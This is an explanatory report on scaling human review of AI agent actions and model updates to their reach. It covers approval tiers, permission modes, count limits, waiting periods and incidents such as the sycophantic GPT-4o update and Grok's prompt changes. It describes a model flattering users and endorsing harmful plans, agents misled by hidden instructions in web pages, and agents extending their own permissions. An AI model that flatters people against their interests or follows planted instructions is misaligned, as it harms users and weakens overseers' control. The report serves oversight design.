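An agent can stay under the limit and still correct a million records in a hundred days. This is tolerable for addresses, because misdirected parcels will start coming back within a week or so, and the limit has in effect turned the job into a staged release. It isn't tolerable for permanent deletions, because the agent would still destroy everything, only over a hundred days. A limit on irreversible actions should therefore apply to the total over the agent's whole task, however long that takes.

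The hardest choice is which requests to add together. A limit for each agent fails if fifty agents share the job. A limit for each script fails if the agent rewrites the script slightly every time. A limit for each database table catches both, but it also adds up unrelated changes. Suppose fifty agents each make 396 unrelated corrections in an eight-hour day, and each correction changes ten records. Together they change 198,000 records and use up a limit of 10,000 within half an hour. After that, every harmless correction goes to a reviewer, who will soon start approving them without looking.

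The company could raise the limit for the table to 250,000 and keep a limit of 10,000 for each agent. That would let ordinary work through, but twenty-five agents running the same faulty script could corrupt 250,000 records before anyone looked. This approach also needs one counter that every system checks before it acts. If the counter fails, the company must either stop all its agents or let them run without a limit.

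## How do current rules for AI agents treat the scale of an action?

Official guidance on AI agents rarely calls for a count of effects or a threshold at which a person has to step in, though a company needs both to judge an agent's small requests by their combined effect. Most guidance sorts actions by their potential harm and whether they can be undone, and leaves each company to decide whether a million small effects add up to a large one.

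### Official guidance

AWS has published two pages of advice on approvals. One sets out the three tiers described earlier, which depend on an action's impact and reversibility. The other, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sorts actions by kind. The agent can read data without approval, one person approves each low-risk change, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, sometimes from several people. The two pages conflict even on simple changes, such as correcting one street name. Under the tiers, the agent could do this without approval because the risk is low and the company can reverse it, but under AGENTSEC04-BP02 someone has to approve it.

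Neither page treats a million corrections differently from one, unless the company counts the number as part of the impact. The second page comes closer because it suggests considering how often requests arrive. That measure would flag a million separate requests, but not a single request for a million corrections.

AWS also warns against relying on a language model to choose the tier if the model has read the same untrusted text as the agent, since an attacker could plant text that makes a request look harmless. The final choice should follow a fixed rule. This is a reason to use counts, because a fixed rule can easily compare a number of records with a limit but can't determine how serious an unfamiliar action is.

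The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary framework from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour, and limits set by users. Amounts of money can count, since one of IMDA's examples is a purchase above a certain price. None of the triggers mentions a number of records, messages or people. A very large batch might qualify as unusual behaviour, but IMDA's examples of such behaviour are an agent that opens a database outside its job and one that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.

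IMDA also lists factors that make an agent risky to use at all, including the "scope" of its actions. Scope here means the range of things the agent can do, such as changing data as well as reading it, not how many items it can act on. IMDA does suggest considering how many business processes depend on the agent, but a company would count these once for the whole agent, not for each action.

One of IMDA's case studies describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by scoring each type on severity, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review every step. Its AI agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. For these, the agent proposes a fix and adjusts it until the employee who asked is satisfied. An engineer must approve the fix for another 30%. The agent is not allowed to handle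 the remaining 10%, such as security changes and releases to live systems.

The tier depends on the type of request, so resetting one password and resetting every password in the company would presumably get the same treatment. A reviewer audits a sample of the automated actions every two weeks. If employees filed 1,000 requests a week, the agent could complete about 1,200 of the 2,000 requests filed between audits. Employees would complain if their new passwords didn't work, but probably not if the agent had given them all more access than they needed.

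In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting consensus. Its companion report on AI agents recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval for agents that have proved reliable. "Risk" could include the number of effects, but the recommendation doesn't mention it. This omission matters most for the advice on reliable agents, because an agent that has made 10,000 single corrections without a mistake has provided little evidence that it can write a script to correct a million at once.

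OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists ten main risks of AI agents but does not sort actions into tiers. The risk closest to fan-out is "cascading failures", in which a false signal spreads through automated systems with growing effect. The usual defences are a circuit breaker, which halts the system after repeated errors, and a cap on how many further tasks one step can start. Both limit how far a mistake can spread, but neither involves human review.

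Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, including by overriding their output or stopping them. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, but not one that writes and deploys code. Article 14 would therefore cover a small firm's agent that ranks three applicants, but usually not an agent that updates the software on a million phones, although product security laws might apply to the latter.

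The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which leaves room to consider scale but doesn't mention it. When a system identifies a person remotely by their face or another physical trait, Article 14 requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, even if there is only one match. Scale matters more when the European Commission decides which uses are high-risk, because Article 7 requires it to consider whether a harm could affect many people.

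The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Nannini and colleagues report that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standard on human oversight was still a draft. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for systems meant to work largely without people.

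| Scheme | What sets the level of review | Does the number of effects matter? | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: three tiers | Impact and reversibility | Only if the company treats it as part of impact | A person, in the top tier only |
| AWS: critical decisions | Kind of action and resource, plus signals such as request frequency | The number of requests can matter | Nobody, one reviewer or several |
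| IMDA | Stakes, reversibility, unusual behaviour, users' own limits | Amounts of money can matter | A trained overseer or the user |
| Consensus from the Singapore meeting | Risk, reversibility, sensitivity, the agent's record | Not mentioned | People at points the company chooses |
| OWASP | No tiers | Cascading failures are one of the ten risks | No set approver |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly the system's purpose | Not mentioned | People the company assigns, or two for remote identification |

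These approval rules therefore mostly sort actions by how reversible and sensitive they are, and seldom by how many effects they have. Words like "impact" and "high-stakes" let a company consider scale, but none of the rules sets a number of effects above which review must increase, or asks companies to choose one.

There are practical reasons for this. A company can classify its tools once, while counting effects takes a dry run for every request. No single threshold would suit both a corner shop and a bank, and any threshold gives people a reason to split their requests to stay under it. But IMDA already lets users choose their own limits on purchases, and it could recommend similar user-chosen limits for deleted records or sent messages.

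### Permission modes in coding agents

Coding agents have more detailed rules because they often ask for approval. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the settings in Claude Code as of late 2026.

| Mode | What happens when Claude wants to act |
|---|---|
| Manual | It asks before most file edits, commands and network connections |
| Accept edits | It edits, moves and deletes files in the working folder without asking |
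| Plan | It explores and proposes a plan, and normally can't edit until the user approves |
| Auto | A second AI model checks its actions and blocks risky ones |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses anything that would need a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything goes ahead |

In current versions of Claude Code, new sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode unless the user or the company has chosen another mode. The second model is the filter described earlier. It also blocks actions that target unfamiliar systems or seem to follow hostile instructions that Claude has read. If the filter can't produce a decision, Claude Code generally refuses the action.

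In "accept edits" mode, Claude can use the ordinary delete command on anything in the working folder. The rule depends on where the files are, and Anthropic describes no limit on their number. Location can still be a rough substitute for scale. Claude Code gives special treatment to commands that would erase the whole disk or the user's home folder, and it recognises them by their target without counting files. This works for the largest deletions on one computer, but it wouldn't help with a database, where a command that deletes one row can look much like one that deletes a million.

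According to Anthropic, Claude Code in auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval if the second model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is a sensible response to an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions, but it counts blocked actions rather than effects, so a single permitted command that deletes 48,000 files would not add to the count.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, also sorts actions by type. According to IMDA, it reads files without asking, but by default it asks before editing them, running commands or making network requests. When a command is complicated, CodeBuddy explains it in plain language, including any side effects. That explanation would be a good place to show how many records the command will change.

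*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where scientists use agents to prepare and run computing workflows. The agent can edit project files without asking, but it always needs approval to submit a workflow, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. One approved submission can start many computing jobs. The same rule applies whether a workflow has two jobs or two thousand, but it ensures that a person sees the large ones.

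### How "always allow" grows

Suppose an agent asks to run a program called "fix-street" on one record, and the user chooses "yes, and don't ask again". If the agent's software stores this as permission to run "fix-street" with any settings, the agent can run it on a million records the following week without asking, even though the user spent only a few seconds deciding about one record.

How long such a choice lasts depends on the type of action. Claude Code Playbook's *Permission Modes*, a third-party guide, says that "don't ask again" lasts until the session ends for file edits, but indefinitely for commands in the same project folder. CodeBuddy works similarly. This seems backwards, since a command can do far more than a file edit. It is probably for convenience, because programmers run the same few commands hundreds of times.

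Some prompts let the user approve even more at once. In manual mode, Anthropic lets the user answer a request to run one command with "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and leaves the second model to check the rest of the session. Approving a plan can have the same effect.

People can also grant standing permission without seeing such a prompt. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) argues that installing a "skill", a small folder of instructions and settings for an agent, gives standing authorisation, which a prompt does not. Its three sample skills illustrate three risks from OWASP's list: corrupted memory, misplaced human trust and rogue agents.

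AWS gives the most detailed advice on limiting these permissions. It says each one should cover only a specific command, resource or pattern of settings, and that someone should be able to inspect and revoke it. Higher-risk actions should either not qualify for such permissions or need fresh confirmation on a schedule. AWS advises against ever approving all future actions of a type without restricting their settings. Under that advice, permission to run "fix-street" on one record would not cover running it on a million.

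In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code ignores permissions broad enough to let it run any program, such as "allow every Python script", and restores them when the user leaves auto mode. Tencent's CodeBuddy asks for approval again if a permitted command looks suspicious, for example because it has a second command attached.

An agent that can edit its own settings could extend its own permissions. PegasusAI Studio therefore requires approval for any change outside the user's project folders, including changes to the agent's configuration. Claude Code ignores an instruction in a project's settings files to start in auto or bypass mode, so a downloaded project can't turn off approval prompts that way.

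Developers who build on Claude Code can mark their own tools as "always ask", which stops any stored permission from approving them. However, according to Anthropic's documentation, the auto, plan and bypass modes can still approve these tools before the developer's own approval step runs. A company that relies on the label for its largest actions should check which modes its staff can use.

Companies also need a quick way to withdraw permissions. Clinton describes a switch in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, that cuts off every user's agent from connected systems at once, including in sessions already under way. The switch stops further harm but does not reverse what the agents have already done.

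These limits restrict what a permission covers, where it applies or how long it lasts, but none restricts how many times it can be used or how many records each use can involve.

### Products that do count

Some older software already has limits based on counts. Microsoft Entra Connect copies a company's user accounts from the company's own servers to Microsoft's cloud. If someone accidentally removes a whole department from the list it copies, the program could delete that department's cloud accounts. By default, it halts any export that would delete more than 500 objects, and Microsoft emails a warning. To proceed, an administrator has to look through the pending deletions, turn off the limit with a command, run the export again and turn the limit back on.

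The guidance for agents lacks this kind of rule. The count comes from the system itself, and a person's attention is needed only when the number is unusual. The rule applies even though Microsoft keeps deleted user accounts for 30 days, so its designers evidently didn't think reversibility was enough protection.

It also has weaknesses that a limit for agents should avoid. A company with 200 employees could lose every account without reaching 500, while a university might exceed 500 whenever a class graduates. A limit set as a share of all accounts would suit both better. The count also restarts with each export, and exports run every 30 minutes by default, so up to 24,000 deletions a day could go through in batches of 500. And because the administrator turns the limit off instead of approving a particular list, any deletions queued in the meantime go through too.

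A *rate limit* caps the number of actions in a given time. For example, after a personal Gmail account has sent about 500 messages in a day, Gmail stops it from sending more for up to 24 hours, and the user can only wait. IMDA recommends rate limits to prevent agents from using tools excessively. At 100 deletions a minute, deleting 48,000 files would take eight hours, giving someone a fair chance to notice. But a rate limit on commands doesn't restrict how many effects a single command can have.

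*Spending caps* are the closest common equivalent to a limit on decision leverage, because the total spent depends on both the number of effects and the size of each. The cap has to apply to that total. An agent that may spend up to $200 per purchase without approval can spend $200,000 in a thousand purchases. There is no standard default, so the user or company has to choose the amount and decide who can raise it.

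All these limits need a rule for when nobody is available to approve an exception. IMDA recommends refusing the action. That is safe for a batch of address corrections, which can wait until morning, but the company should make separate arrangements for urgent repairs.

### Research proposals

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to rate an agent by reading its code instead of running it. The rating covers two aspects of impact (the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in) and three aspects of oversight (how the program coordinates its agents, how often it consults a person, and how well people can see what it is doing). Each aspect gets one of three levels. For actions, an agent that only talks is at the lowest level, one with a fixed set of tools is in the middle, and one that can write and run any code is at the highest.

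Three researchers used the scale to rate ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular toolkit for agents. By their ratings, five could run any code, had few restrictions on their environment, and never consulted a person. The raters agreed fairly well overall (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed much less about actions, with a kappa of 0.30, partly because developers can add tools that don't appear in the toolkit's code.

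This method could help a company decide which agents need the most scrutiny before it installs them. It isn't meant to measure fan-out, so an agent with one tool for editing customer records would get the middle rating for actions whether that tool could change one record or all of them.

Nagaraj and Lee's *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* also proposes rating whole agents. It recommends that banks keep a register that assigns each agent a tier based on reversibility, blast radius and the number of steps the agent takes between human checks. The tier therefore accounts for reach only as a property of the agent. A bank could use the register to decide what limits an agent needs, but it would need another rule for alerting a reviewer when today's request is a thousand times larger than yesterday's.

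*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of when a small AI model should hand a step to a larger one, assigns each request to one of four tiers based on reversibility and blast radius. The tier depends on the tool's settings as well as its name, so it can reflect the size of a request. A narrow search of someone's files is in the lowest tier, but a bulk export with the same tool can be in one of the top two. Deleting emails in bulk and deleting a recurring event are both in the top tier. The tiers are research labels, not a security standard, and "bulk" is a yes-or-no category, so deleting thirty emails and deleting three million could get the same label. Still, a company could easily use a tool's settings to assign tiers, because they are visible before the agent acts.

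*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and proposes a design in which software checks every use of a tool as it happens. The design uses a risk score, with volume as one of its signals, to decide when the agent needs further approval. The paper derives seven requirements for a sound system and identifies "aggregation bounds", or limits on what many permitted actions add up to, as a major gap in existing systems. Filling that gap would require a cumulative limit like the one described earlier.

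### Has anyone tested whether tiers reduce harm?

No published test appears to have compared the harm that follows tiered approval with the harm that follows using the same approval for everything. The closest is a test of limits in *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a system developed mainly at the AI company Perplexity. RATION gives each task its own rules. Some come from the user's request, such as "at most $200 per transfer" or "at most three emails". Others come from records of similar tasks, including which tools the agent normally uses, how many times it uses any tool, and how many times it changes something. Each count is normally limited to the level that 95% of past harmless runs stayed within.

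RATION blocks any action that breaks one of the user's rules or tries a tool that isn't on the list. If the agent exceeds a normal count, RATION pauses it and asks it to reconsider, then raises that limit by half.

Du and colleagues tested RATION against attackers who hide instructions in the web pages and files an agent reads. On the hardest of four sets of tests, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time with RATION, compared with 38.7% without it, and agents completed at least as many of their users' tasks. On the other three sets, no more than 1.4% of attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that limits tailored to a task can reduce harm from attacks without making agents complete fewer tasks. But the tests used the running totals together with the lists of permitted tools and recipients, so the results don't show how much the running totals contributed.

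The tests also involved attacks, and an agent's honest mistake may look different. A faulty script that corrupts a million addresses could count as a single change, well within the normal range. RATION would stop it only if the user had set a limit on the number of records and the agent's request included that number. The normal limit also rises automatically. If it started at 20 changes, an agent that ignored every request to reconsider would push it above a million after only 27 requests. Du and colleagues note that a company could send such cases to the user instead, which would be safer for large or permanent changes.

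Anthropic compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The rates also apply only to flagged sessions, and neither mode has tiers based on the number of effects.

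A company with enough large requests could test whether a longer review reduces harm by randomly assigning each request to its usual review or the longer one. If 2% of large requests caused harm under the usual review and 1% did under the longer one, the company would need about 2,300 requests in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few companies handle that many large requests, but the biggest providers of AI agents probably do.

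## How should changes to an AI model or its instructions be reviewed?

The companies that provide AI agents also approve changes to the models themselves, and some of these approvals trigger more effects than almost any others. A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its *system prompt*, the instructions it receives with every conversation. New weights alter every later conversation with the model and every agent that runs on it, so agents at unrelated companies can start making the same mistake on the same day. A new system prompt usually affects only one product, but that product may have hundreds of millions of users.

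These changes are also hard to review by reading them. Nobody can compare two sets of weights and say how the model's advice on quitting a job will differ. A system prompt is plain English and often fits on a few pages, but its effect is much harder to predict than a twenty-line script's effect on a database. The reviewer has to decide what to look for, then run the changed model and see what it does.

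A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can often protect itself by staying on a fixed version and testing the next one before switching. This divides one large approval into many smaller ones. Chatbot users, however, normally get whatever version the developer has made the default.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because it had made the model *sycophantic*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. It then published a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), who had found the first "relatively thin", likened the second to a good report on a system outage.

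OpenAI updates a model by first training it to imitate good answers and then using *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up data probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

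The combined model then went through the company's usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Expert testers | How the model feels in use | Some said it felt slightly off |
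| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against vague unease among some of its experts. It relied on the test results, and later called this "the wrong call".

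The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the update encouraged one user in 10,000 to do something they later regretted, it could have affected up to 50,000 people. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model endorsing harmful statements. Restoring the old version stopped the bad advice but did not help anyone who had already acted on it.

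### A trial that measured the wrong thing

The user trial was the first stage of a staged release, and it seems to have run as designed. But it failed because it mostly measured whether people liked the update, which had been trained partly on what people liked. A model that pleases users at the expense of their interests does well in both the training and the trial.

A larger trial wouldn't have helped. Going from 1,000 side-by-side comparisons to a million would have cut the margin of error on the share of users who preferred the new version from about three percentage points to a tenth of a point, but that would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. A longer trial might have done better, since someone can enjoy being told that their business plan is brilliant and regret it a month later. OpenAI admits that it neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over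 time.

The expert testers were right this time, but they may have been just as uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI doesn't report how often that happened. Rather than block every update that makes an expert uneasy, a company could test for the problem the expert suspects. Staff could write 200 conversations in which a user describes a bad plan, and count how often the old and new versions endorse it. If the old version endorsed 10% of the plans and the new one 30%, the difference would be about five times its standard error. A small team could probably do this in a day or two.

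OpenAI's new rules partly do this. The company said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It would block a launch over problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

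One lesson OpenAI drew was that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It had expected this to be "a fairly subtle update" and hadn't announced it. The company misjudged how severe the change would be but knew to within a few per cent how many users it would reach, so a rule based on the number of users would have flagged the update when a rule based on expected severity did not. But the extra review would have helped only if it had included a new kind of test.

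### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three public failures in 2025 involving the instructions for its chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X. In February an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee hadn't asked anyone at the company for confirmation. Users spotted the new line because xAI let them read Grok's instructions, and the company removed it.

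In May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process (Newsday, 2025). The company promised extra checks so that no employee could modify the prompt without review, and began publishing the prompts on GitHub for public comment.

Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to another program accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt. The instructions were active for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies. xAI says its other services that used the same model were unaffected.

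Engineers experimented with the instructions and identified the lines that had caused the problem. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. A reviewer could easily have approved either, since a radio station might give a presenter the same advice. But in a thread full of hate speech, reflecting the tone meant producing more hate speech. After the incident, xAI tested the repaired system on simulated versions of the threads that had triggered the problem. Similar hostile threads would have been a good test before the release too.

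The accidental instructions may not have been the only cause. PolitiFact cites a report by The Verge that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's published instructions the weekend before, telling it to assume that the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. An academic quoted in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) thought that the changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce toxic content.

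The first two failures resemble Amazon's outage of 5 March, because one employee could change the instructions for every user without a second person's approval. The July failure is different because a rule that nobody may edit the prompt without review can miss a program that adds lines to it afterwards. Publishing the prompt leaves the same gap if readers see the approved file and not the text that reaches the model. It would be safer to approve the complete text and have software block anything that doesn't match it.

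### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Developers increasingly use their newest models to help build the next ones, so approving one model can also affect later models. If a model with a hidden flaw writes training code or selects training data, it could pass the flaw on to its successors.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents this as a first step towards a legal speed limit. The worry is that AI models might soon build their own successors without human understanding, and the wait would keep a new model from starting on the next generation at once. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed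 limit’ on AI* (2026), the evaluator METR had found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues. It has paused the general release of new frontier models and begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

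Most of the published criticism is that 14 days is too short. Amodei's proposal for legislation is 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. Critics have also estimated how much time the shorter wait would buy if Anthropic kept it up:

| Estimate | Delay from a 14-day wait | Main assumption |
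|---|---|---|
| Häggström | 84 days until AI is beyond the company's control | Six more generations of models, with no progress during the waits |
| Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* | 37 days until superintelligence | Research continues with the previous model |
| Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | The wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress |

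The last two estimates both use forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their rough agreement is weak evidence. But Gould and Bostock argue convincingly that, because the previous model is only slightly worse, banning the new one for two weeks slows research much less than halting research would. The three also disagree about what to conclude. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop developing such models altogether. Lifland wants a pause and an international agreement, but considers the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful practice for longer ones.

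These estimates are about the speed of AI progress and don't show whether two weeks is enough to find a flaw. The published commitment restricts what Anthropic does with the model but doesn't require any particular test during the 14 days, so they could pass without any review. It also covers only models that advance the frontier, so it wouldn't apply to an update like OpenAI's, which changed a model's personality but not its abilities.

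annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a wait that is closer to review. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact weights, and for a fixed number of days could use that version only for safety testing. The fingerprint would stop the developer from testing one version and using another. The period would start at ten days and might rise to ninety, partly because some problems in more capable models, such as those that appear only in long tasks or among many cooperating agents, take longer to find.

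Even then, rare faults could go unnoticed, as they do in the early stages of a release. If 5,000 employees each had fifty conversations a day with a new model, a fault that appears once in ten million conversations would have about a 30% chance of turning up in two weeks. If 500 million people then had one conversation each, the fault would turn up about fifty times. Testers have to provoke rare faults deliberately, as with the hostile threads for Grok.

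### Approving later changes to a medical AI in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device in advance, which is almost the opposite of a waiting period. Without this, a manufacturer may need a new application when it significantly changes a device, which is awkward for AI software that improves with new data. The manufacturer describes its intended changes in a *predetermined change control plan*, which is part of the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

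Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that such a plan should describe the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it for new brands of scanner. The plan could require each new version to find at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans before any hospital receives it.

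This is a standing permission, but much narrower than "always allow". Ballard Spahr notes that it removes the need for a new application only for *covered* changes. The FDA puts its effort into the one approval that many later versions depend on, and the test is repeated for every version. ITIL handles standard changes similarly, except that here a regulator approves the procedure.

Small losses could still add up. Suppose a plan required only that the share of tumours detected fall by no more than half a percentage point with each update. Ten updates could each pass and together lower that share by five points, or 500 more missed tumours in every 10,000. A good plan would therefore compare each version with both its predecessor and the version the FDA originally authorised.

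Plans of this kind suit tasks with a known right answer, such as detecting a tumour on a scan, where doctors can usually settle whether one is there. A chatbot developer could write a similar plan for routine updates, listing tests that each one must pass, but OpenAI's list in April 2025 would have had no test for sycophancy. The plan would need a way to add tests, and perhaps to suspend the permission when testers notice something that no test covers.

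### A software recall for robotaxis

Like a model update, a vehicle software update can change many machines at once, but with physical consequences. In 2025 some robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove on while children might still have been crossing. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles by sending them new software. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, said Waymo had repaired them all by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

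Many owners never bring their cars in for ordinary recalls. Waymo runs all its own vehicles, so Electrek (2026) puts the completion rate for its software recalls at close to 100%. That rate measures how many cars received the update, which doesn't show that the update worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district counted five more illegal passes in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to resolve the problem. Waymo said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

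Both statements could be true, and a staged release would have been a slow way to check. If the 19 incidents happened over about three months, a tenth of the cars would have had about one every seven weeks. Waymo would have needed about twenty weeks without an incident in that group to be fairly confident that the update had made any difference. It could have run hundreds of trials in a day with simulated school buses, or with real ones on a closed track.

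The school district wanted Waymo to stay away from schools while children were arriving and leaving. That would have worked whether or not the new software did, but Waymo would have lost some rides.

### Legal duties that depend on reach

The EU AI Act takes the number of users into account in its rules for general-purpose models, but not in its rule on human oversight. It puts extra duties on providers of models with *systemic risk*, roughly meaning that the models' capabilities or reach could cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also add models based on criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is reach, and the law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered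 end users also counts, but has no threshold.

A company whose model is in this group must test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Wider reach therefore brings more scrutiny, which is consistent with the case for scaling review. But the criterion applies to the model as a whole, so it doesn't distinguish an update that reaches all the model's users from one that reaches a few, or set how much more testing the larger one needs.

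The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring review of individual changes. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies, which include X, must assess the risks of their services every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

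The second duty depends on both reach and expected severity. The number of users is fairly easy to check, but the company itself first judges whether a change is critical. A company that expected "a fairly subtle update" could honestly decide no assessment was necessary. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring a short standard set of tests for every change that reaches more than a certain number of people, and a full assessment only if those tests find a problem.

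### When a delay withholds a fix

This testing takes time, and most updates are improvements. While a developer tests a better tumour detector, doctors keep using the worse one. This is a problem for the argument that far-reaching changes need longer review, because delaying a change that would reach more people also harms more people.

The earlier formula for review hours can be adapted to show this. Suppose a good update is worth b per user per day and a bad one costs h per user, that the chance of a bad one is p, and that the chance of missing a fault after t days of testing is e^(−kt). With N users,

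cost = N·b·t + N·p·h·e^(−kt)

Both terms are proportional to N, so N drops out when we look for the best waiting time:

t* = (1/k) · ln(kph / b)

Suppose an update is worth one cent per user per day but has a 5% chance of being faulty, in which case it would cost each user $10. Suppose also that every two days of testing halve the chance of missing the fault. The best wait before release is then about eight days, whether the product has a million users or 500 million. If the update fixes something urgent and is worth ten cents per user per day, the best wait falls to under two days.

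On these assumptions, a larger fan-out justifies spending more on testing during the delay, because the testers' pay is spread over more people, but it doesn't justify a longer delay. If twice as many testers found faults twice as fast, the best wait in the first example would fall from eight days to five, and fewer faults would get through. OpenAI probably needed a test for sycophancy much more than another month's delay.

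The result changes if harm grows faster than the number of users. That could happen if thousands of companies rely on the same model and can't cover for one another when it fails. Under the earlier assumption that a tenfold larger loss is a hundred times as bad, one factor of N remains in the logarithm, so each doubling of the number of users adds two days to the best wait. Runaway self-improvement would be a more extreme case. The possible loss hardly depends on how many people use the model, so this formula can't settle whether a 14-day or 90-day wait is right.

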